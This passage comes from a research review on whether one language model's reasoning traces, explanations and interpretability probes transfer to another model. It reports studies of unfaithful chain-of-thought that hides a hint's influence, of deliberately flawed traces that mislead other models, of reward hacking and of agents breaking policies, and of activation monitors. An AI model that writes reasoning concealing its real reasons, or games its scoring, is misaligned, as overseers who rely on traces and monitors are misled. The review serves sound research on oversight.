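A follow-up study, *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined when a trace becomes useful by cutting traces into ten parts and giving weaker models, the receivers, the first part, then the first two, and so on. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, when receivers had to answer at once, 94.5% of first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer. When receivers could continue the reasoning, 88.1% came earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice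 test of knowledge, most first correct answers came before the trace gave the answer even when receivers had to answer at once, probably because they already knew some of the material.

Studies disagree about how much a partial trace helps a model solve problems beyond its own ability. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, found that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace could be enough for a weaker model to solve competition problems it had previously failed. In Li and Goyal's *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025), no model given a stronger model's partial trace solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that all ten tested models had failed. Part of the conflict comes from this choice of problems. When each model was tested on the problems it had failed itself, which include easier ones, the best result was 35%.

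Flawed reasoning from one model can also mislead another. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) had four models write reasoning traces for seven others. The receivers reached the writer's conclusion on 80.5% to 96.6% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Copying may explain much of this, because the prompt told the writers to end by stating the answer. The researchers then asked each writer to insert one fatal error into its reasoning and leave out the final answer. After reading these traces, receivers got wrong 28% to 49% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own.

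Larger size did not protect the receiving models from flawed reasoning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model abandoned more correct answers than the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on all four benchmarks. The overall rates may understate vulnerability, because a DeepSeek model used to write the flawed reasoning often declined to insert the error and returned sound reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that reliable transfer is not evidence of good reasoning, since wrong conclusions transfer in the same way as right ones.

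### What fifteen researchers preferred

Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to judge traces for MedCalc-Bench problems. The traces came from four sources: GPT-OSS-20B, DAPO-Qwen-32B and two ensembles. Participants rated how clear each trace was, how easily the answer followed from it and how confident they were that they had understood it, and then ranked the four. Sources with higher consistency got better ratings, but the ratings were less strongly related to accuracy.

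This suggests that people and models may respond to the same qualities, such as explicit steps that lead to one conclusion. If so, a reader's confidence in a trace would be a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because a clearly written mistake would also get high ratings.

The study is too small to establish this. With only four sources, a perfect rank correlation would occur by chance once in 24 tries. The study also could hardly show whether accuracy mattered, because receivers' average accuracy was between 0.38 and 0.40 whichever source the traces came from. The significance tests use 375 pairs of ratings, but 15 people who each saw five examples can supply at most 75 separate comparisons between two sources. GPT-OSS-20B, which got the lowest ratings, ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so participants may just have disliked terse text.

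The participants also didn't use the traces for a task. Pal and colleagues explain that many lacked the medical knowledge to do so. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that ratings of quality can differ from behavior. People rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded them 61% of the time in the final round.

A better way to test trust is to have people decide whether an answer is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with 25 people per condition and difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the AI's answers were wrong.

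| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's abstract says that traces increase acceptance regardless of correctness, but in these figures they increased acceptance only of right answers. The concern is better supported for traces that participants found helpful. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't. The paper's other figures imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, compared with 44% in the second. Participants therefore relied on a trace's apparent helpfulness more than its weak link to correctness justified.

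### Training that raises agreement without accuracy

In their last experiment, Pal and colleagues trained two small models on MedCalc-Bench with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They gave the original five receivers traces that the two models produced before and after this training.

| Author of the trace | Author's own accuracy | Receivers' accuracy | Receivers' consistency |
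|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.12 → 0.45 | 0.25 → 0.44 | 0.25 → 0.46 |

The Llama model improved on every measure. After training, receivers given the DeepSeek model's traces agreed far more often but were no more accurate. Their accuracy, about 0.30, is what the five models average with no trace. A developer who measured progress by agreement between receivers would therefore have seen a large improvement without any gain in accuracy. The experiment covered only two models, so it shows that consistency can rise when accuracy does not, but not how often this happens.

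### Why a persuasive trace need not be faithful

None of these transfer tests measures how the author reached its answer. The researchers give the receiver a piece of text and compare the receiver's answer with others, so the comparison doesn't include what happened inside the author before or while it wrote the text.

Suppose a prompt includes the remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. One model chooses B because of the remark, then writes a trace that gives plausible scientific arguments for B and doesn't mention the professor. Another model reads those arguments without the remark and also chooses B. The two models' answers are perfectly consistent, but the trace omits the reason for the first model's choice. A blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, describes a similar experiment. Smaller models that had not seen a hint received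 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model had written under the hint's influence. As the title indicates, the misleading reasoning carried over.

One model's reasoning trace can be useful for another because much of its content is about the question, regardless of which model wrote it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a Llama model's traces improved a judge's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) found that even a single model, asked the same question in two languages, can reach the same answer by different steps or by the same steps in a different order.

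*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that unfaithful traces also occur, though rarely, on ordinary questions without planted hints. It concluded that traces are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Testing whether a trace is faithful requires experimenting on the model that wrote it, for example by deleting the professor's remark and checking whether the model still chooses B.

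## Another model's account of why a model answered as it did

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may both predict that an employee will soon quit, and each may explain why. Claude's explanation serves as a proxy explanation of GPT-5.2 if someone uses it to guess how GPT-5.2 will judge the next employee. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that explanations from other models improved such guesses about nine tenths as much as the model's own explanations did. The model's own explanations were slightly better in all five model families. Mayne and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access, the idea that a model can explain itself better than an equally or more capable outside model can. Other studies have found no such advantage.

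### Normalized simulatability gain

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Mayne and colleagues tested this as follows.

1. Give the target a case, such as a patient's record, and ask for a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
2. Pick a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differs in one or two features.
3. Show a predictor (another language model) both cases and the target's first answer, and ask how the target will answer the second case.
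4. Ask again with the explanation added.
5. Give the target the second case and check both predictions.

The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes on balance:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 34.7%. An NSG of zero means the explanations don't help, and a negative one means they make predictions worse.

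The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical, one each covered income, bank marketing and employees who quit, and the last consisted of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The results are averages over five predictors. Every target's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model and 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. NSG varied even more by dataset, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas.

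No explanation could reach an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always named the model's most common answer would score 77.8%. The model's explanations scored 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### Swapping explanations between models

To test whether any sensible explanation would help the predictor, whichever model wrote it, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three largest or strongest models of each family and left out predictors related to either model. The table shows the NSG in percent, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

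| Target's family | Target's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92% |

Someone who only wants to predict the target loses little. Without an explanation, predictors got about 28% of the GPT-5 family's answers wrong, so the family's advantage of roughly four points of NSG amounts to about one more correct prediction per hundred. But the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval was above zero in every family.

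The share of the gain that borrowed explanations keep also varies with the pair of models. Explanations swapped only between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at four levels of reasoning effort, kept between 72% and 90% of it.

The average hides cases where another model's explanation misleads. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude both predicted that a new employee on a low salary would leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on the employee's short time at the company, and Claude on the low pay and junior position of someone with a degree. In the second case, the employee had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other's. The two models had agreed on the first case for different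 reasons, like the hypothetical lenders who approved the same applicants, one by income and the other by home ownership.

Like the per-input check that Liu and colleagues used for LIME, the swap uses the proxy's explanation only when the two models' answers match. The figures therefore don't cover cases where the models disagree. The outside model had also explained its own answer, and the researchers passed that explanation to the predictor as if it were the target's.

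Some of the gain that remains when the explanation comes from another model may have little to do with the target's reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors too often expected the target to change its answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as explanations correcting a bias in the predictor. However, any text that argues for the first answer could make a predictor more likely to expect the target to keep it, even if the target's reasons were different. Separate scores for the cases where the target did change its answer would show how much this matters.

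Explanations raised accuracy by only about 5 points for the two strongest predictors, which made this mistake least often, compared with 11 or 12 points for the other three. Explanations may therefore help less as predictors improve.

### Highly misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in 5–15% of cases, depending on the target model, including 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

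In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited a principle against taking active measures that cause harm, and GPT-5.2 wrote that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve, though a reader relying on either explanation would have expected them to continue again. The men died in both versions, which suggests that gender influenced the choice, although neither explanation gave it as a reason.

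In another example, from the income data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000. It explained this mainly by her occupation and didn't mention race or marital status. It then gave the opposite answer for a Black, divorced manager who was otherwise the same. But in the income data overall, changes in race, sex or age were no more likely than other changes to accompany a misleading explanation. In the breast-cancer data, the strongest association was with radiation therapy, where a change raised the risk of a misleading explanation by a factor of 1.83.

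The term "highly misleading" is somewhat too strong, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation. Some of these cases may just be hard to predict. The 5–15% rate is also for models' explanations of themselves. The rate for borrowed explanations could be higher, since they can fail in the same ways and can also describe reasons the target never had, as in the employee example.

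### Transfer in question answering

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* seems to show a larger loss when one model's explanation is used to predict another model's answers. A Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. The judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage and predicted the same model's answer to another question about that passage. The test used 1,204 such question pairs and three target models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

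The ratio of these two numbers is 76%, but they describe different targets. The other two models, Mistral and Qwen, were harder to predict even from their own reasoning, which gave gains of 18.4 and 22.3 points. Those gains average 20.3 points, so the gain from Llama's reasoning was about 90% of the gain from the models' own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues got a similar result with different data and much stronger models.

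The reasons for the transfer may differ, though. In one example from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning given to the judge already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention this office. Reasoning like this can reveal the second answer whichever model wrote it. The concise justifications that the models wrote after answering improved predictions by only 3 to 4 points. Among the Qwen 3 models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that short explanations were more useful than long reasoning traces. A trace is probably most useful when it contains facts that the next question also depends on.

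### Studies that found no consistent own-model advantage

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behavior directly, without writing an explanation for anyone else. In one task, a model estimated how often a particular edit to a prompt would change its answer. The researchers then ran the original and edited prompts several times each and compared the results with the estimate.

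Even strong models make simple mistakes when predicting their own answers. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train open models to make these predictions, and tested whether each model predicted its own behavior better than another model could. The stronger Qwen model sometimes predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. They did find an advantage for self-prediction when they paired Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that success depends at least as much on general capability as on whether a model is predicting itself.

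An own-model advantage can exist even when a stronger outside model wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models' scores are as follows.

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Qwen predicts Llama better than Llama predicts itself. But the two self-predictions add up to 0.27 and the two cross-predictions to 0.22, so each model does better on itself than its general ability would suggest. A comparison in only one direction can't separate general ability from self-knowledge.

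In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in both directions. They collected unexpected behavior from models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the output range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it.

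They used such experiments to build yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and, separately, on questions about each other. After training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Because this held in both directions, the difference in the models' general ability can't explain why neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

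Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had not been through the training, also did well. It saw only the target's transcript and the proposed edit, but its AUROC scores were within 0.03 of those of the trained targets. AUROC is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

### The argument over privileged access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the standard test for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model on questions about its own behavior, such as whether its answer to a certain prompt would be an even number or what the answer's second character would be. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the first model predicts its own behavior on new kinds of prompts better than the second model does, they argue, it must be using information that wasn't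 in the training data.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behavior through further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions shifted toward the new behavior. The researchers suggest that the model may work out internally what it would answer and then report a property of that answer, which would require no insight into why it gives the answer.

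The ability was narrow. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't improve their performance on related tasks that require self-awareness.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a different explanation from Song and colleagues: a model predicts another model better the more similar the two are, and every model is most similar to itself. After accounting for similarity, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) added a test of whether models could judge the temperature of their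 own text, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. They did no better than other models judging the same text, and no better than chance.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes a position between the two. It accepts that models predict themselves better and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned, but it finds no evidence in these experiments that models are aware of their own processing.

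Similarity could also explain the results of Mayne and colleagues. They excluded explanations from the target's own family, so they compared the target's explanations only with those of relatively different models. If an explanation from another GPT-5 model helped predict GPT-5.2 as much as GPT-5.2's own did, the advantage would come from similarity, and a user could get it from a related proxy.

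Order is another complication, because the researchers randomly asked for the explanation before or after the answer. When the explanation comes first, it is in the model's context and can influence the answer. It may then predict the model's behavior well even if the model had no access to hidden information when writing it.

### Whether the results conflict

The four main studies tested different things:

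| Study | What the outside model knew about the target | Task | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Many examples of its behavior | Predict a property of its next answer | 17 points for Llama 70B over GPT-4o |
| Mayne and colleagues | Nothing, but it gave the same answer | Explain an answer so that others can predict similar cases | Small, in all five families |
| Zeng and colleagues | Many examples of its behavior | Predict how often an edit changes its answer | Inconsistent |
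| Karvonen and colleagues | Many examples of its behavior | Predict whether an edit changes its behavior | None |

The second row differs from the last two mainly in what the outside model had learned. In the swapping experiment, the outside model had no chance to learn that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to an employee's time at the company. A model trained on hundreds of GPT-5.2's predictions might pick this up. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found is therefore compatible with finding no advantage once the outside model has been trained.

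Binder and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the others, because GPT-4o also had many examples. The difference may be due to the task. The second character of a model's next answer follows few general rules, so past examples help little, while the model itself can run the computation that produces the answer. The effect of an edit, by contrast, often depends on things an outsider can see, such as misleading parameter names. Karvonen and colleagues note that Binder's team found no privileged access when the question was about the influence of hints in a prompt, which is closer to the task Karvonen's team studied.

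Model size may also matter. The tests that found no advantage or an inconsistent one used models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, while Binder's main example had 70 billion. But Mayne and colleagues found an advantage even for Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Training doesn't always remove a model's advantage in explaining itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), trained models explained their own internal activity and the effect of removing parts of the input better than more capable models did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable, which fits these results better than saying that models always or never have it.

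### What other models have in common with the target

A model explaining another model's answer can describe how models are likely to respond to the task. Most capable models will treat chest pain as a sign of heart disease and a misleading name as a possible cause of a coding error, so one model's explanation in such cases is a reasonable guide to another's behavior. The explanation won't reliably cover what is peculiar to the other model unless the explaining model has studied it.

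How much is peculiar depends on the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated this for 12 models on nine tests. They measured how often each model did something in different situations, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many school and university subjects. They then calculated the correlation $r$ between one model's rates and the average rates of the others. With $c$ as the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share of the variation that is specific to the model is

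$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

If $r$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.9, for example, the share is 56%. The actual share was about 4% on a test of which subjects a model finds difficult, and as high as 97% on tests of whether AI agents break the policies they are supposed to follow.

The other models' average behavior predicted the target's behavior well only where the specific share was low. The correlation between the two was 0.83 for subject difficulty and 0.89 for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but −0.09 for one of the policy tests. The target's own predictions on that test were also poor, with a correlation of only 0.11 even after it had seen the exact test items.

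Across all nine tests, models' predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their own behavior when they could see the items. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a higher correlation with a model's behavior, 0.35, but averaging has an advantage because it cancels out some of the individual errors. In a fairer comparison, which used each model's predictions separately, they matched its own behavior (0.27) hardly better than other models' behavior (0.25). When the researchers gave both a target model and an outside model a record of the target's past behavior, the outside model predicted the target's behavior better (0.28) than the target did (0.19).

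These forecasts predicted how often something would happen and didn't explain individual answers, so they don't contradict the swapping experiment. But they point to one advantage of an outside account. When a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a capable AI agent in general. If the target can't be measured, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar model or asking about AI agents in general.

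## Another model's tools used to read internal activity

With an open model, a researcher can examine the numbers the model computes on the way to its answers, as well as the answers themselves. Working out what those numbers represent takes a lot of labor for each new model, so reusing work done on another model would help. Researchers can train an outside model to describe the target's internal activity, or translate a measuring tool from the proxy to the target. In recent tests, both methods worked well on inputs like those used to set them up, but often failed on others.

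### Activations, directions, probes and features

An activation is the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one stage of its computation. Llama-3.1-8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers per token after each of its 32 layers.

Many properties of a text correspond to a direction in the space of these lists. Suppose a list has only three numbers, and the average activation is (3, 1, 0) for positive reviews and (1, 1, 2) for negative ones. The difference, (2, 0, −2), is a sentiment direction. We score a new activation by multiplying it by the direction, number by number, and adding up the products. The positive average scores 6 and the negative average −2, so we set the threshold halfway between them, at 2. A review with the activation (2, 5, 0) scores 4 and counts as positive. A direction used with a threshold like this is a simple probe. Adding the direction to a model's activations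 while it writes is called steering, and it can change the model's behavior.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need someone to choose a property and label examples of it. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature that is strongest on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be named "city names".

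None of these tools works directly on a different model. Two models may represent sentiment equally well but in different patterns of activations, so Llama's sentiment direction would give meaningless scores on Qwen's activations.

### Models trained to describe Llama's activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compared several models as explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received one of Llama-3.1-8B's feature directions in place of a word, along with a question about its meaning, and learned to produce the feature's published label. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers added a linear projection, a matrix of learned weights that converts the direction into a vector the explainer can use. They say they did this because the models differ in width, the length of their internal vectors, but their appendix lists the same width for Qwen3-8B and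 Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B's projection therefore only had to map one model's representations to the other's, without changing the vector's length.

The researchers held back 1,550 features for testing, and a language model judged how well each description matched the published label. They also tested the explainers on full activations from web text, which have no labels. For these, another language model, called a simulator, read the description and predicted how strongly the direction would appear on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, times 100.

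| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned initial projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
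| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of 5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

Qwen gets at least 90% of the target's score on held-out features, on either measure. On full activations it gets only 42%, and it does worse than copying the label of the most similar training feature. Qwen would have looked like a sound proxy to a developer who tested it only on held-out features.

This is probably because the held-out features came from the same dictionaries as the training features. A full activation mixes many features, and Qwen's projection had translated only single ones.

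Llama-3.1-70B was much larger than the target but scored lowest on full activations, at 12.6. The score rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained its projection to convert the small model's activations into the large model's activations for the same web text. Part of the gain may have come from training on full activations, which the other projections never had.

### Why similarity mattered more than capability

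Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and similar training, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The advantage therefore comes from similarity to the target, which may also explain the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. The researchers measured how closely each model's activations matched the target's on the same text. The match was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 21% for the 70B model with its aligned projection, and 0.1% for Qwen, and the scores on full activations fall in the same order. Qwen could still represent the same things as the target, because the 0.1% shows only that it arranges its numbers differently.

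An explainer has to interpret the direction it receives in terms of its own activations. In a close relative of the target, the direction already has roughly the right meaning, but an unrelated model must first learn a translation, however capable it is. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the advantage comes from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The training curves are consistent with this. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

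If translation is the obstacle, more training in translation should help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a separate adapter for each target model and layer, first to reconstruct the original text from activations and then to answer questions about it. After this training, Qwen3-4B answered questions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations nearly as well as Llama did, scoring 0.274 against 0.286 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. The paper describes the answers as a readout of the information in an activation, but they don't show which information caused the target model's output.

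Even a model's description of its own activity can be wrong. A person who reviewed 100 of the trained explainers' worst-rated descriptions attributed about 44% of the low ratings to poor published labels and only about 27% to clear errors by the explainer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses a related method that trains two copies of the target model, one to describe an activation and one to rebuild it from the description. The descriptions include false claims about the input text, and further training doesn't make these less frequent.

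### Predicting the effect of an intervention

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* also trained models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment. In activation patching, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In input ablation, they removed a hint such as "The answer is B" from a multiple-choice question. The table shows the percentage of results that the explainers predicted exactly.

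| Experiment | Target | Target as explainer | Other model as explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, but reading internal activity contributed little. Even when trained to predict its own patching results without seeing the inserted activation, Qwen scored 59.9, higher than Llama did with the activation. Input ablation involves no activations, and a model can predict what it would answer without the hint by answering the question.

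*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for monitors that predict whether a hint or an injected instruction changed a model's answer. Monitors that read activations from a reformatted copy of the conversation came within 0.014 AUROC of those that read the original activations.

### Carrying a tool through a linear map

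In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) translated the tool instead of training an explainer. They tested all 110 pairings of a proxy with a target among 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

1. Run both models on the same unlabeled prompts and record each model's activation at the last token.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the proxy's.
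3. Pass the proxy's activations for a set of labeled examples through the map, and compute the direction from the results.
4. Use this direction on the target.

If each row of $X$ is a proxy activation and each row of $Y$ the target's activation for the same prompt, both with their averages subtracted, the map is the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\lVert Y - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, so the map gives little weight to anything that hardly varies in the data.

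The researchers transferred three tools from one model to another. The sentiment probe works like the example above and was built from 50 positive and 50 negative movie reviews. The correctness direction comes from *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) and is the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions. It is used to answer a new question by scoring each possible answer and picking the one with the highest score. The refusal direction is the difference between activations for harmful and harmless instructions, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

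They compared each carried tool with the target's own:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{result with carried tool} - \text{result with no tool}}{\text{result with own tool} - \text{result with no tool}}$$

On ARC, a set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gets 52% right when it picks the answer it assigns the highest probability, and 78% with its own correctness direction. A direction carried over from another model that reached 65% would have a recovery of 50%.

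The table shows recovery in percent, except in the last column, which gives the probe's accuracy.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math only | 2 | −66 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Ordinary questions from nine datasets | 54 | 16 | 77 | 81.7 |
| The same, plus similar task prompts from other datasets | 88 | 73 | 82 | 88.6 |
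| The same, plus prompts from the tool's own task | 102 | 88 | 98 | 89.6 |
| No map, random direction | 1 | −150 | −6 | 52.2 |
| No map, target's own tool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.5 |

A negative figure means the result was worse with the tool than without it. Random directions recover almost nothing, even when they come from the proxy and go through the same map, so the successful tools don't work merely by disturbing the target. With prompts from the right task, the sentiment probe carried over from the proxy is as accurate as the target's own.

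Training the map on prompts about the right subject isn't enough. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet the correctness direction recovered only 16% on ARC. That direction applies to a question followed by a proposed answer, but the map's training prompts contained only questions. When the researchers added questions with possible answers, without marking which were correct, recovery rose to 88%.

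### A score that needs no labels

Armstrong and colleagues turned this pattern into a coverage score between 0 and 1, which measures how much of a tool lies in directions along which the map's data vary. If $\delta$ is the tool in the proxy, the score is

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta S\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X$$

For example, suppose activations have two numbers and the tool is (0.6, 0.8). In the map's data, the first number has a total variation of 9, the second never changes, the two are uncorrelated, and $\lambda = 1$. $S$ multiplies the first number by 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and the second by 0. This leaves (0.54, 0), so the coverage is 0.54. If new prompts give the second number a total variation of 9 too, the result is (0.54, 0.72) and the coverage rises to 0.9.

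The researchers proved that if the two models correspond linearly, the expected carried tool differs from the target's own by an angle $\theta$ with

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It equals 1 if the target holds the same numbers as the proxy in a different order. In that case, a coverage of 0.54 gives a bound of 57 degrees. The actual error is 53 degrees, because the map has lost the tool's second number. After the new prompts, the actual error is zero, although the bound is still 26 degrees.

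Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. For refusal, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. The runs are not fully independent, because they reuse the same 11 models with different maps and random seeds.

The same coverage score can also mean different things for different tools. At a coverage of about 0.65, the correctness direction recovered 77% on TruthfulQA in one set of runs and 43% on ARC in another, while refusal would almost certainly fail at that level. A low score is a reason for caution, but predicting recovery from it requires experience with the particular tool.

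Coverage also does not help in choosing a proxy, since it had no correlation with refusal recovery across pairs when every pair used a map fitted on ordinary questions. To choose one, the researchers instead put translated activations into the target and measured how much its next-word predictions changed. Choosing the proxy that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%, while the best choice in hindsight would have given 80%.

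### What a carried tool saves

The method requires access to the target's activations, so it can't explain a closed model such as GPT-4o, but it needs no labels for the target. A sentiment probe transferred to the target using 10 unlabeled reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labeled reviews.

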